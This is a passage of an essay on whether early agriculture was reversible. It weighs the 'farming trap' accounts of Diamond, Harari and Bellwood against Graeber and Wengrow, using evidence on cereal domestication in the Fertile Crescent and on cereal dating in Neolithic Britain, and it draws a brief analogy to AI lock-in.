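# Was early farming reversible? Prehistoric experiments with cultivation and what they say about AI lock-in

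## The claim that farming was a trap, and the case against it

The origin of agriculture was the shift from living on wild food to living mainly on crops and livestock. It began after the last ice age, separately in several parts of the world, and almost everyone alive today depends on farming. Older books call the shift the Neolithic (New Stone Age) Revolution, but many archaeologists now prefer "transition" because it took thousands of years.

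Popular histories often describe farming as a trap. In these accounts, it made most people's lives worse, but they could not give it up once they had started. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow rejected this view in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that for thousands of years people grew a few crops without relying on them, and moved in and out of cultivation as it suited them. A similar question about whether people can reverse course arises in the argument that advanced AI could cause lock-in, a state in which an earlier choice has become very hard or impossible to undo.

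### Foraging, cultivation, domestication, agriculture

Foraging means living from wild food by hunting, gathering and fishing. Cultivation is the work people do to help plants grow, such as preparing ground, sowing and tending. The plants may be entirely wild. Domestication is a genetic change that makes a plant or animal depend on people. When wild wheat ripens, for example, the ear shatters, and the spikelets (small husked packets of grain) fall and work their way into the soil. A mutation stops the shattering, so the grain stays on the stalk until somebody harvests it. This makes harvesting easier, but the plant dies out if nobody sows the seed. Agriculture, in the strict sense, is an economy in which domesticated crops and animals supply most of the food.

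Cultivation, domestication and reliance on farming don't always occur together. People can cultivate wild barley for centuries without domesticating it, and they can plant fully domesticated maize while getting most of their food from the river. A mixed economy is a lasting way of life that combines foraging with some cultivation or herding. The archaeologist Bruce Smith calls it low-level food production and regards it as stable in its own right, not as a stage on the way to farming.

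Archaeologists disagree about what counts as the start of agriculture. In *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers*, Denham and Donohue set out the competing tests. Some scholars look for any tending of domesticated species, and others for a diet that relies on them. A third group looks for reliance on cultivated food, whether or not the plants are domesticated, and Denham looks for a whole way of life reorganised around growing food. The choice of test can move the date by thousands of years. In northern Syria, on Graeber and Wengrow's account, people were cultivating wild cereals by about 10,000 BC, but domestication was not complete until nearer 7000 BC.

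The choice matters just as much for stopping, because a village that gives up agriculture has to find most of its food elsewhere, while a family that gives up a garden only changes how it spends the spring.

Crow Canyon Archaeological Center's *The Neolithic Transition* lists ten independent centres of domestication, in southwestern Asia, China, Mexico, New Guinea, South Asia, Africa, eastern North America and three parts of South America. Their first domesticated species appeared between 9500 and 3000 BC. Graeber and Wengrow count 15 to 20 centres. Farmers in southwestern Asia grew wheat, barley, lentils and peas. Those in China grew rice along the Yangtze and millet further north, Mexicans grew maize and beans, and South Americans raised potatoes and llamas. New Guineans grew bananas and sugar cane, and Africans south of the Sahara grew sorghum and pearl millet. The people of Mexico knew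 nothing of wheat, so their turn to farming and that of southwestern Asia are close to being separate trials of the same change, and their outcomes can be compared.

### The trap

Jared Diamond's three-page magazine essay *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987) is the best-known modern statement of the claim that farming was a trap. Diamond attacked the assumption that people took up farming because it gave them more food for less work. He pointed out that living foragers did not work very hard. One group of Kalahari Bushmen spent 12 to 19 hours a week getting food, and the Hadza of Tanzania spent 14 hours or less. In a month of plenty, the Bushmen ate 2,140 calories and 93 grams of protein a day.

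Diamond conceded that foragers who have lived beside farmers for thousands of years are poor evidence for life before farming, so he turned to skeletons. In Greece and Turkey, the average man's height fell from 5 feet 9 inches towards the end of the ice ages to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people switched to intensive maize growing around AD 1150, George Armelagos and his colleagues compared bones from before and after the switch. The farmers had nearly 50 per cent more of the enamel defects that point to malnutrition, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Armelagos estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

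This is serious evidence, but it concerns agriculture in the strict sense. The evidence from Dickson Mounds concerns a switch to intensive maize farming, thousands of years after people first domesticated plants in the Americas. The low point in Greek and Turkish heights also came long after farming reached the region. We can learn little from either case about people who sowed a little wild barley beside a lake and went on hunting.

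Diamond argues that people "got trapped" in farming through population growth. As foraging bands slowly grew at the end of the ice ages, they had to choose between limiting their growth and producing more food, and some chose to produce more. A mobile mother has to carry each child until it can keep up, so foragers space births about four years apart, while a farming mother can bear a child every two years. Farmers outbred foragers and came to live at roughly a hundred times their density. They could then drive their neighbours off or kill them, because "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter". In this account, most foragers gave up their way of life because they lost their land, not by choice.

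The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the idea to a far larger readership in *Sapiens*, where he called the Agricultural Revolution "history's biggest fraud". He credited the phrase to Diamond in an interview with Michigan Public (2015), although Diamond's essay says "mistake". In Harari's section on "The Luxury Trap", foragers in the Middle East camped for a few weeks each year beside good stands of wild wheat, and stayed longer each generation until the camps became villages. They began to keep back seed, then to hoe, weed, water and manure. Settled women could have a child every year and wean it early on porridge. The extra children ate the extra grain, so the village needed more fields. Harari writes that the Jericho oasis could feed a band of about a hundred fairly healthy people around 13,000 BC, but by around 8500 BC it held a crowded village of a thousand who suffered far more from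 disease and malnutrition.

Then he asks why people did not abandon farming when the plan went wrong. One reason is that the change took generations, so by the end nobody remembered having lived differently. Another is that population growth "burned humanity's boats". If ploughing had raised a village from 100 people to 110, he says, ten of them would have had to volunteer to starve before the others could go back, and so "the trap snapped shut." He later adds a third reason, which resembles Diamond's. Some bands refused to farm, but it took only one farming band in a region to overwhelm the rest by weight of numbers.

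Harari also considers that people may have knowingly accepted harder lives for religious reasons. He points to Göbekli Tepe in southeastern Turkey, where foragers raised monumental stone pillars around 9500 BC within about thirty kilometres of the hills where einkorn wheat was probably first domesticated.

The archaeologist Peter Bellwood makes the scholarly version of this claim in *First Farmers* (2005). He treats the adoption of agriculture as an "all-or-nothing" change and, as Denham and Donohue report, compares it to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon with his army, which committed him to civil war. According to Khan's summary in *The day of the farmer*, Bellwood argues that the first farming populations expanded rapidly and largely replaced the groups that did not farm.

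Bellwood bases the hard division between foraging and farming partly on the *Ethnographic Atlas*, in which the anthropologist George Murdock recorded how far several hundred recent societies relied on hunting, fishing, gathering, herding and cultivation. Bellwood argues that few of them live between foraging and farming, while Smith used the same atlas to argue that a great many do. Denham and Donohue reanalysed the data and found that the answer depends on the region and the crop. Societies that grow cereals get 78 per cent of their living from farming on average, and those in Africa and Eurasia cluster tightly at the high end. Societies that grow root or tree crops average 64 per cent, with a much wider spread. Societies that spend more than 15 per cent of their time on gathering and more than 15 per cent on cultivation are common in the wet tropics and in parts of North America. Denham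 and Donohue think livestock is the most likely reason for the regional difference, because people in Africa and Eurasia grew fodder for their animals and spread the animals' manure on the fields, which tied them more closely to both herding and cultivation.

So the Rubicon fits some kinds of farming much better than others. The atlas is also weak evidence about prehistory, as Denham and Donohue themselves insist. Most of its entries describe societies after colonial contact, at the end of thousands of years of history. It is also hard to use as evidence that farming was irreversible, because it records each society at only one point in time. A people who had farmed for centuries and then given it up would count as foragers.

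### Two claims, one of them testable here

Diamond and Harari claim both that farming made the average person worse off and that people who had taken it up could not go back. Bellwood's Rubicon concerns only the second claim.

Farming could have made people worse off without being impossible to give up, and the reverse is also possible. But the trap narrative uses the first claim to support the second. If farmers were shorter, sicker and overworked but kept farming anyway, it looks as though something was preventing them from stopping. This inference assumes that they did keep farming, which can be checked against the record of people who may have stopped.

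The strongest claim about reversibility is that no people that took up farming could ever give it up, and a single well-documented case of farmers who quit would refute it. Harari makes a narrower claim at the opening of his next chapter, that no *complex* agricultural society could sustain itself if it went back to hunting and gathering, because farming had raised the population too far. By his figures, the world held 5 to 8 million foragers around 10,000 BC and 250 million farmers by the first century AD. A few hundred people leaving their fields for the forest would not weaken his claim. A large farming population that went back without most of its members dying would weaken it, as would evidence that the dense, dependent stage came much later than the first fields did.

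### Graeber and Wengrow's answer

Graeber and Wengrow mostly take the second route. They make their case on farming in two chapters of *The Dawn of Everything*, and the subtitles indicate their position. Chapter 6 is about "the revolution that never happened", and chapter 7 is about how farming "hopped, stumbled and bluffed its way around the world".

The critique in *The Dawn of Everything* begins with Harari's suggestion that we look at the story from the viewpoint of wheat, which he says manipulated a comfortable ape into looking after it. The book compares this to the Garden of Eden, with the fruit itself as the serpent. It also objects that Harari's version hides the people who tried out soils, seeds and ways of harvesting. These are criticisms of how he tells the story, and Harari could accept them without changing his argument about population.

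The slow pace of domestication is a more substantial objection to the claim that farming was a trap. Experiments with wild wheat, begun in the 1980s, showed that simple harvesting methods can bring about the key mutation in as little as 20 to 30 years, and in 200 at most. A farmer needs only to cut the ripe stalks with a sickle or pull them up, then sow the seed on fresh ground away from wild stands. If the needs of the crop had driven human behaviour, domestication should have followed cultivation within a few generations. In the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to western Iran, it took about 3,000 years. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people spent this time "moving in and out of cultivation" and kept it from becoming a burden. Serious cereal farming requires weeding, threshing and winnowing, which would have interfered with hunting, craft, travel and festivals. People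 who could sow on the mud left by a seasonal flood, with no digging or irrigation, had little reason to take on more work.

In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), the historian Walter Scheidel collects the book's other figures: 3,000 years in northern China, 3,000 or 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico. He is hard on Graeber and Wengrow, but he grants that the slowness, the overlap between foragers and farmers and the occasional reversals are all "true and important". He objects that farming was still a trap, even if it took hold slowly.

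The slow pace of domestication does less damage to Harari's argument than Graeber and Wengrow suggest. Harari also describes the rise of farming as very gradual, with no single step separating the gatherer of wild wheat from the farmer. His first reason why nobody turned back, that people forgot how they had lived before, requires the change to be slow. The main disagreement is over dates and how much people depended on farming. Harari has wheat domesticated by about 9000 BC, and villages such as Jericho living mostly off a few domesticated species by 8500 BC. Graeber and Wengrow place the end of domestication some 2,000 years later than Harari does. If they are right, and if people in the meantime still got much of their food from the wild, then the population pressure that prevents a return to foraging in Harari's account had not yet built up, and people could have gone back for a very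 long time.

A long delay shows that people did not hurry into dependence on farming, but it does not show that anyone took up farming and later gave it up. The claim that people were "moving in and out" of farming needs examples of people who did both.

Graeber and Wengrow use "play farming" to mean growing crops without becoming farmers, as they think many Amazonian peoples did for millennia. They also call this way of life "the ecology of freedom", after a book by the American anarchist Murray Bookchin. An essay in The Immanent Frame quotes the core of the idea as the tendency of human societies "to move (freely) in and out of farming". In *A prolegomenon to some future history*, an email conversation with the environmental scholar Lisa Sideris, Wengrow explains the debt to Bookchin by saying that how people treat the non-human world is bound up with how they treat each other. Scheidel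 objects to the word "play" because getting food every day must have been serious business however people did it. The claim doesn't depend on that word, but it does require that people could lose or abandon a crop without going hungry.

The freedom in question is mainly political. Graeber and Wengrow name three basic freedoms: to move away, to disobey arbitrary commands, and to imagine a different social order and bring it about. They think people exercised all three for most of human history, and that some societies switched with the seasons between having chiefs and having none. Their main question is how humanity later "got stuck" in a single form of hierarchical rule. They do not answer it outright, but they suggest that people lost these freedoms, and they look for the causes in the decline of women's autonomy and in how violence became part of household life and relations of care. Wengrow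 told Sideris that the book was meant to ask better questions "without necessarily offering definitive answers".

Graeber and Wengrow's political hope, as a sympathetic reviewer puts it (Fischer, in *Book Review*), is that "we can become unstuck". They mean unstuck from hierarchy, and nobody in the debate proposes that eight billion people give up farming. *Material conditions and human freedom* (Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues, 2024), an exchange to which Wengrow contributed, lists their denials that there was an irreversible agricultural revolution, still less an irreversible transition to states. Graeber and Wengrow admit that in the long run people became "enslaved" to wheat, rice, millet and maize, and that modern life is hard to picture without these crops. But they object to reading that outcome back into the beginnings of farming.

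Both sides accept that farming is irreversible now. The remaining disagreement is about when it became irreversible, and whether early cultivators could give it up by choice or only because of a catastrophe.

### What to ask of each case

Some of the evidence cited against the trap narrative concerns people who never farmed, rather than people who gave farming up. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America lived well without farming, probably on purpose, and Graeber and Wengrow emphasize how peoples define themselves by refusing what their neighbours do. But a refusal to start farming is weak evidence about whether farmers could stop. The relevant cases are those of people who had cultivated, and the more they had depended on it, the more weight the case carries. These cases can be sorted using five questions.

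- Did a people reverse, or only a region? In a reversal by a people, a community or its direct descendants give up cultivation or agriculture. In a reversal in a region, agriculture disappears from a place, possibly because the farmers died or left and others moved in. From a layer of soil without cereal grains the two look identical, and archaeologists need burials, ancient DNA or continuity in tools and houses to tell them apart. Only the first kind shows that farmers could change course. The second is quite compatible with a trap, since those inside may have perished in it.

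- Did they give up crops, or all farming? People who stop sowing wheat and keep their cattle still live by producing food. They have changed farms, so to speak, without leaving farming.

- Did they choose it? Drought, exhausted soil, epidemics and raiders can all end cultivation, and so can a better opportunity elsewhere. Prehistoric people left no statement of their reasons, so the answer usually rests on timing (whether the climate turned first, for instance) and on what else they could eat.

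- How long did it last? A few bad harvests can empty the granary without altering anyone's way of life. A thousand years without cereals is another way of life, and one that could support people.

- What ended it? Some peoples may have gone back to farming on their own account. If instead farming newcomers or a colonial state closed the episode each time, then Diamond and Harari would have a point even where their account of the village fails: what people could undo at home, their neighbours might not let them keep undone.

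## The Fertile Crescent, where cultivation came long before dependence on crops

People in southwestern Asia were gathering wild cereals 23,000 years ago. They were probably sowing them by about 9500 BC, but few people lived mainly on domesticated crops before 8000 BC. In that time, communities could have taken up cultivation and dropped it again. Graeber and Wengrow think they did, mainly because wheat and barley changed so slowly under cultivation. Whether that is a good reason depends on what makes cereals change.

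### How a harvest alters a cereal

The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter from the top down as they ripen, because the joints of the stalk inside the ear give way one after another. In barley, the genes *BTR1* and *BTR2* control the breaking, and a plant in which either gene stops working keeps its ear whole. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* (Hebelstrup, Azariadis and colleagues, 2023) describes how easily this can happen. When breeders treated wild barley seed with a chemical that causes mutations, several of 10,000 descendants had unbreakable ears.

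Such plants leave few offspring in the wild, so they are very rare there. *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, the Catalan version of Hillman and Davies's 1990 English article on harvesting experiments, estimates that wild einkorn, one of the early wheats, has one such plant for every two to four million of the ordinary kind. Domesticated wheat does no better without people. Hillman and Davies note that grain constantly spills beside tracks and threshing floors in the Near East, yet nobody finds the domesticated plant growing wild there. Hebelstrup and colleagues write of a "point-of-no-return" in a crop's evolution, but even after a plant passes it, the people who sow it can still eat something else.

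When people cut a ripe stand with sickles, many of the ordinary ears have already dropped some of their grain, and more falls as the blade shakes the stalks. Mutant ears, which don't shatter, keep all of theirs, so mutants make up a slightly larger share of the harvest than of the stand. If people eat the whole harvest, the next year's plants are no different, but if they sow some of it on fresh ground, the new stand starts with the larger share of mutants, and the next harvest raises it again. Sowing on the old ground weakens the effect, because last year's fallen grain sprouts there too, and nearly all of it comes from plants that shatter.

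Small differences in harvesting method can stop domestication. People who cut their cereals green, before any ear has broken, take wild and mutant plants in the same proportions as they grow in the field. People who beat ripe ears over a basket catch the grain that falls easily, which favours the wild type. Hillman and Davies distinguished pre-domestication cultivation, which ends in a changed crop, from "non-domestication cultivation", in which people sow and reap every year and the crop stays wild until they get domesticated seed from somebody else. They thought that nobody selected the mutants on purpose at first, because ears ripen unevenly and one that was still whole would have looked late. Farmers would have noticed the mutants only when they reached perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the crop.

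Archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, track domestication through bits of ear that people charred by accident. A spikelet that dropped by itself has a smooth scar where it broke off, while threshing a domesticated ear leaves rough scars. The share of rough scars at a site is the usual measure of how far domestication had gone, but about a tenth of the scars on modern wild barley are also rough, so a few rough scars don't prove domestication. For emmer, another early wheat, the profile of the scar is a more reliable guide. It is flat in the wild plant and looks lifted in the domesticated one.

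*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) uses these signs at two settlements 25 kilometres apart in the Wadi el-Hasa in southern Jordan. At Sharara (about 9250–9200 BC) and in the early village at el-Hemmeh (about 9400–8700 BC), only a few barley scars were rough and no emmer scar was lifted, so the people there were eating wild-type cereals. In the later village at el-Hemmeh (about 7500–7000 BC), both crops were domesticated.

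### Two centuries or three thousand years

Hillman and Davies harvested wild-type cereals by methods that the first farmers could have used, measured how strongly each method favoured the mutants, and put the results into a mathematical model. Graeber and Wengrow's figure of 20 to 30 years, and 200 at most, comes from this work. The wait for a first mutant would have added little to that time. At 200 spikelets to the square metre, a hectare holds two million plants. A family of five that got a quarter of its calories from grain would have sown between a third of a hectare and three hectares, and should have had a mutant within about five years. Even on a tenth of a hectare, one would probably have appeared in 10 to 20 years.

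Allaby, Fuller and their co-workers used the charred remains to reach a very different figure. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) estimates that domestication took about 3,000 years. The dates that Whitlam and colleagues give for the whole region agree with this. Archaeologists have inferred cultivation at more than a dozen sites in the Fertile Crescent, many of them from the period that began around 9700 BC. Ears that hold their grain did not become dominant until between 7500 and 6300 BC, 2,200 to 3,400 years after that period began.

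Both figures can be right. Wheat and barley mostly pollinate themselves, so mutants and ordinary plants breed almost as separate lines, and a steady advantage for the mutants multiplies their ratio to ordinary plants by the same factor every year. If that ratio starts at one in two million and doubles at each harvest, mutants make up half the crop after 21 harvests. With an advantage of 10 per cent they need about 150 harvests, and with an advantage of half of one per cent about 2,900. The experiments measured the effect of consistent sickle harvesting, whereas the remains reflect what people actually did, which was evidently much less consistent.

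The evidence for cultivation is weaker at the start of the 3,000 years. Archaeologists cannot observe sowing directly, so they inferred early cultivation largely from plump grains and the seeds of weeds that they associated with tilled fields. Whitlam and colleagues cast doubt on both signs. Barley grains at early el-Hemmeh were already nearly as large as those from the later village (2.40 by 1.64 millimetres on average, against 2.47 by 1.77), although the early ears were wild and the later ones domesticated. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which reflect how much water a plant had, showed that better-watered plants tended to bear bigger grain, though water explained only about a quarter of the variation. The weeds resembled those of untilled wild stands, though this result rests on nine samples, none from the later village. Early cultivation may therefore have amounted to little more than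 keeping grazing animals off a stand and reseeding it now and then, and some of the earliest "cultivators" may have been gatherers in a wet valley.

Even if cultivation began only around 8700 BC, when people at el-Hemmeh were still eating wild-type cereals, the change would have taken more than a thousand years across the region. El-Hemmeh alone could not prove this, because no settlement is known there for the 1,200 years between the two villages. In that time the crop could have changed quickly, or farmers could have brought in a crop that had already changed. The case for slow change depends on many sites, which show a rising share of rough scars when put in order of date.

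### The case for fast, deliberate domestication

Shahal Abbo, a plant scientist, and Avi Gopher, an archaeologist, reject that case. They argue that people in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria knew what they were looking for and domesticated each founder crop in a short episode, and that the crops then spread as a package. *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* (2015) summarises their view as the "core area one event" model. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, observes that the argument over whether domestication was fast or slow goes back to Darwin and that opinion has swung regularly between the two.

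Their strongest recent argument comes from the wheat genome. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, point out that emmer has two working copies of the gene that makes the ear break. A plant that loses one copy has an ear that shatters at the top and holds at the bottom. A single ear therefore leaves both smooth and rough scars, so scar counts don't show how many plants of each type there were. The count also depends on harvest time, because early harvesters collected the whole ear and late ones found only the lower part, with its rough scars. After a few days of heat in April 2021, Peleg and colleagues saw large stands of such half-ears on Mount Gilboa in Israel.

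The half-ear also makes deliberate selection more plausible than Hillman and Davies supposed. In 20 years of surveys, Peleg and colleagues never found a wild emmer plant with a fully unbreakable ear, but they found populations with half-ears. These plants survive better in the wild than fully unbreakable ones would, and a forager could have noticed them.

Peleg and colleagues also argue from lentils and peas. Wild legume seeds lie dormant, so most of what a farmer sows does not come up that year, and experiments suggest that growing them isn't worthwhile until somebody finds a plant whose seeds sprout freely. If so, legumes would have been domesticated before anyone cultivated them on any scale. Peleg and colleagues see no reason why cereals should have taken millennia if legumes changed fast.

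Their criticism seriously weakens any precise rate calculated from scars, but it weakens the overall trend less. The half-ear problem is much smaller in barley, where losing either gene stops the whole ear from breaking (though some crosses give intermediate ears), and the early barley from the Wadi el-Hasa is nonetheless wild. Half-ears should also have left rough scars in the early emmer samples, but the two Jordanian villages have none of the lifted kind, although people there ate mostly barley and left little emmer. The legume argument applies to cereals only if people domesticated the whole set of crops together, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Whitlam and colleagues still describe the slow, many-centred account as "widely accepted", but they now come close to the critics' position that large grains don't prove cultivation.

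Much of Graeber and Wengrow's argument depends on this. If Abbo and Gopher are right, the people who ate wild-type cereals for those centuries were mostly gatherers who had not begun to cultivate, so they could not have been moving in and out of cultivation.

### From slowness to freedom

Even if the change was slow, people need not have kept stopping cultivation. Allaby and colleagues argue that selection on the ears was far weaker than the experiments had suggested, and list habits that could have weakened it, including leaving fields fallow, harvesting in different ways and restocking with seed from wild stands. Restocking is especially effective. If mutants have a 10 per cent advantage at harvest, a farmer can cancel it by taking one basket of seed in eleven from the wild each year. Emmer does seem to have a mixed ancestry, as *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a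 Dynamic Model* (2013) argues, which fits with people moving seed about and combining it. There is also some evidence for green harvesting, since researchers in an earlier study of el-Hemmeh took torn scars on the barley as a sign that villagers cut and processed it unripe.

Rye is a useful comparison because it became a crop in Europe among people who were already farmers. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (2025) reports that rye grains became 29 per cent broader during the first millennium BC and estimates that this took 500 to 1,000 years. Rye's estimated rate of change is about two to six times that of wheat and barley. Grain size changed more slowly than shattering in Fuller's worldwide comparison, which Nature Middle East (2014) summarised. But rye still took centuries to change in fields that people ploughed and reaped every year, so a cereal can change slowly even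 when its growers are fully committed to farming.

So a village could have sown barley every year for thirty generations, cut it green, and left behind ears that look wild. How far people depended on the crop is a separate matter, and Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Plant Coevolution*, have a model that separates the two. In it, the number of people that a place can support is

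*K* = *B* + *P* × *u*,

where *B* is the number that other foods can feed, *P* is the number of crop plants and *u* is how many people each plant feeds. People in turn raise the number of plants, so the two populations can push each other upwards, and plants and people may also change their characteristics as they go. The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to any site. Its runs produce many different routes to farming. The equation does make one thing plain, though. As long as *B* is larger than the number of people living there, they can drop the crop and still eat, whatever its ears look like. Once the population has outgrown *B*, they cannot.

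The slow change in the ears gives limited support to Graeber and Wengrow. Farmers who restocked from wild stands still had those stands within reach, and farmers who barely tilled had invested little that they would lose by leaving, so both could probably have stopped. Showing that some of them did stop requires evidence from particular communities.

### Ohalo II to the first villages

The oldest candidate is Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee from about 23,000 years ago. Its people ground wild barley on a flat basalt slab and may have baked with it. In *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming*, Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015) argue that the camp's people also sowed cereals on a small scale. Their evidence is the quantity of wild wheat, barley and oats, the presence of plants that later became field weeds, sickle blades, and more rough scars on the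 cereal remains than a wild population should have. They do not claim that the cereals were domesticated, and they found no evidence that cultivation continued in the next period. They compare this early cultivation to the failed trials of new techniques familiar from the history of technology.

The Natufians were foragers who appeared in the Levant about 14,600 years ago. The early Natufians lived in settled camps during a warm, wet spell. At Shubayqa in northeastern Jordan, people baked bread from wild grasses around 14,400 years ago, thousands of years before anyone there had a domesticated cereal. The climate turned cold and dry during the Younger Dryas, from about 10,950 to 9550 BC, and the later Natufians moved about more. Yerkes, Khalaily and Barkai (2012), in *Form and Function of Early Neolithic Bifacial Stone Tools*, report that many archaeologists see this increased movement as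 a response to the change in climate, though others have proposed different explanations.

Researchers disagree about whether the Natufians cultivated anything. Hillman argued that the inhabitants of Abu Hureyra on the Syrian Euphrates did so around 13,000 years ago, citing weed seeds, food plants outside their natural range, wear on sickle blades and changes in grain size. Peleg and colleagues see problems with each of these. Moubtahij, McCormack and colleagues (2024), in *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food*, accept that the Natufians planted wild cereals, but their own study shows that eating a lot of plants need not lead to farming. They measured isotopes in the teeth and bones of foragers buried at Taforalt in Morocco between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago. On a scale where plant-eaters are at about 2 and meat-eaters at 3, the adults averaged 2.4, much like early farmers in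 the Levant. No local domestication followed, and domesticated species reached the region from the Near East about 7,600 years ago.

After the Younger Dryas, people in the Levant settled again, in villages up to ten times the size of Natufian camps. Yerkes and colleagues describe the villagers' economy between about 9700 and 8550 BC as still based on hunting and gathering. The residents of Sharara and el-Hemmeh ate wild barley with some emmer, pulses, figs and pistachios. People abandoned most villages of this period after 200 to 400 years.

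Real agricultural systems took shape over the next two millennia, and stone tools show when heavy work began. Axes from the early villages averaged under 40 grams and were good mainly for carpentry. Later ones averaged 120 grams and had polished edges that could withstand felling trees. Yerkes and colleagues examined 40 pieces from Motza, near Jerusalem, dating from about 8600 to 8200 BC. They found light axes of the old type alongside the first signs of felling, including one old-style axe that somebody had resharpened by polishing. People were beginning to clear forest for fields and pasture. By 8000 BC, they lived in large villages, herded animals and stored their harvests, but still gathered a wide range of wild foods.

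Between about 6600 and 6000 BC, people abandoned many of the large villages. Archaeologists still disagree about why. Some blame a cold, dry spell in the same centuries, others soil that people had ruined by cutting down trees and overgrazing, and others quarrels within crowded communities.

### Sowing on river mud, and Çatalhöyük

Graeber and Wengrow's picture of farming as easy to do and easy to abandon depends heavily on people sowing in floodplain mud, which took little work. Rivers and lakes that flood each year leave behind wet, fertile silt with few weeds. The best patch moves from year to year with the water, so people have little reason to fence one or improve a field over a lifetime. A family that skips a season loses only that season's grain.

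Floodplain sowing was certainly possible, and the weeds of untilled ground in the Wadi el-Hasa are consistent with it. The isotopes there support it less well. Barley from early el-Hemmeh, which stood on a terrace above the floodplain, averaged 15.9 parts per thousand. Values below 17 indicate that barley was short of water, so this barley does not seem to have grown on wet silt. The wheats averaged 17.4, which counts as well watered for wheat, so they may have come from damper ground. Whitlam and colleagues cannot tell whether people planted the wheats there, gathered them there, or harvested the two cereals in different years. Floodplain sowing seems to have been one early practice among several.

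The fullest example in *The Dawn of Everything* is Çatalhöyük, a large settlement on the Konya plain in central Turkey, founded around 7400 BC and occupied for well over a thousand years. Its people grew cereals and kept sheep and goats, but their art is full of wild animals, and they mounted the horns of wild cattle on their walls. Graeber and Wengrow argue that its farmers sowed on the wet ground around the town. They think the townspeople herded, sowed, harvested and hunted in different seasons, and suggest that social arrangements changed with the seasons too.

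Some archaeologists have put many of the town's fields on drier land some distance away, which would have meant more work and less freedom to skip a year. The more serious difficulty is that people can farm seasonally and still depend on their crops. Most farmers in temperate climates have slack months, and a household that hunts in winter may still rely on the summer harvest. Çatalhöyük is also a late example. Its people had domesticated crops and flocks, and they stayed in one place for more than forty generations. If life there was as seasonal as Graeber and Wengrow think, it is good evidence that early agriculture left room for other ways of getting a living and perhaps of organising a community, but not that anyone there gave agriculture up.

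### Did anyone stop?

Ohalo II comes closest to a reversal of cultivation. If Snir and colleagues are right, a group of foragers there tried sowing cereals, their successors did not carry on, and people did not try it again for some ten thousand years. The reversal would be very small, because the camp lived on wild food throughout and never depended on what it sowed. Both the sowing and its abandonment are also uncertain. The sowing is inferred from scars and weeds, and the later dispute is about how reliable those signs are. Snir and colleagues also say that plant remains are lacking from the sites that come immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the practice ended with the camp or continued undetected elsewhere.

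The later Natufians gave up settled life and became more mobile, but the evidence that the early Natufians had been sowing is too thin to say that they also gave up cultivation. People left some early Neolithic villages after a few centuries, but they may have continued cultivating at the next place, and later sites in the region have more domesticated cereals.

The people of the large villages had depended on crops and herds, and they kept both when they left. Farming continued in the period that followed. Motza had Neolithic inhabitants for nearly five thousand years, and woodworkers there and elsewhere replaced the axe with a new tool, the adze. On present evidence, no community in the Fertile Crescent gave up agriculture, and none has been shown to have given up cultivation that it had relied on for food.

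The lack of a proven reversal in the Fertile Crescent is weaker evidence that nobody gave up cultivation than it sounds, because wild wheat and barley grow there anyway. A family that sowed wild barley for fifty years and then went back to gathering it would have left the same smooth scars, plump or thin grains and weeds of untilled ground in both periods. Short or partial reversals could therefore have been common among early cultivators without leaving traces that an archaeobotanist could recognise. They are much easier to detect where no wild cereals grew, because grain in a hearth there means that somebody had sown it.

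## Britain, where cereals were adopted and then largely given up

The wild ancestors of wheat and barley never grew in Britain, so grain found there is better evidence of farming than grain found in the Fertile Crescent, although some of it may have come by trade. This makes Britain a much better place to look for people who stopped growing cereals. Farmers from continental Europe introduced the crops around 4000 BC. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) argued that cereal growing did not last. They proposed that people in Britain lived largely by herding between about 3300 and 1500 BC, a period that includes the building of Stonehenge, and returned to arable farming in earnest only in the Middle Bronze Age.

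### Dating the grain itself

Archaeologists used to date a grain by the pit in which they found it. This is risky, because roots, worms and ploughs carry small charred objects down into older layers, and people have grown cereals all over Britain for the last 3,500 years. Stevens and Fuller list grains found in Neolithic pits at Harlington, west of London, that date from AD 380–580, AD 1020–1230 and some time after AD 1480. At White Horse Stone in Kent, a Neolithic longhouse contained wheat from the first centuries of farming, but barley from one of its postholes was more than two thousand years younger.

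Such strays are common. Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, report that 19 per cent of the dates on crop remains in their collection fell around 500 BC or later, although archaeologists had thought the remains were much older. In Ireland, 20 of 187 dated crop seeds were strays. At Durrington Walls, a large enclosure near Stonehenge, none of the dated cereal grains was Neolithic, even though the excavators worked carefully and sampled systematically.

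Stevens and Fuller therefore used only dates on the plant remains themselves. They collected more than 700 dates from the British Isles for crops and edible wild plants, chiefly hazelnuts. The dates run from the Mesolithic, when people foraged and did not yet farm, to the end of the Bronze Age.

A radiocarbon measurement gives a range of possible years, some likelier than others. Stevens and Fuller added the ranges of all their dates together to make a curve, called a summed probability distribution, that is high for centuries from which many dated remains survive and low for centuries from which few do. They took the height of the whole curve as a measure of population size, because more people leave more rubbish, and the balance between cereals and hazelnuts as a measure of how far people relied on crops.

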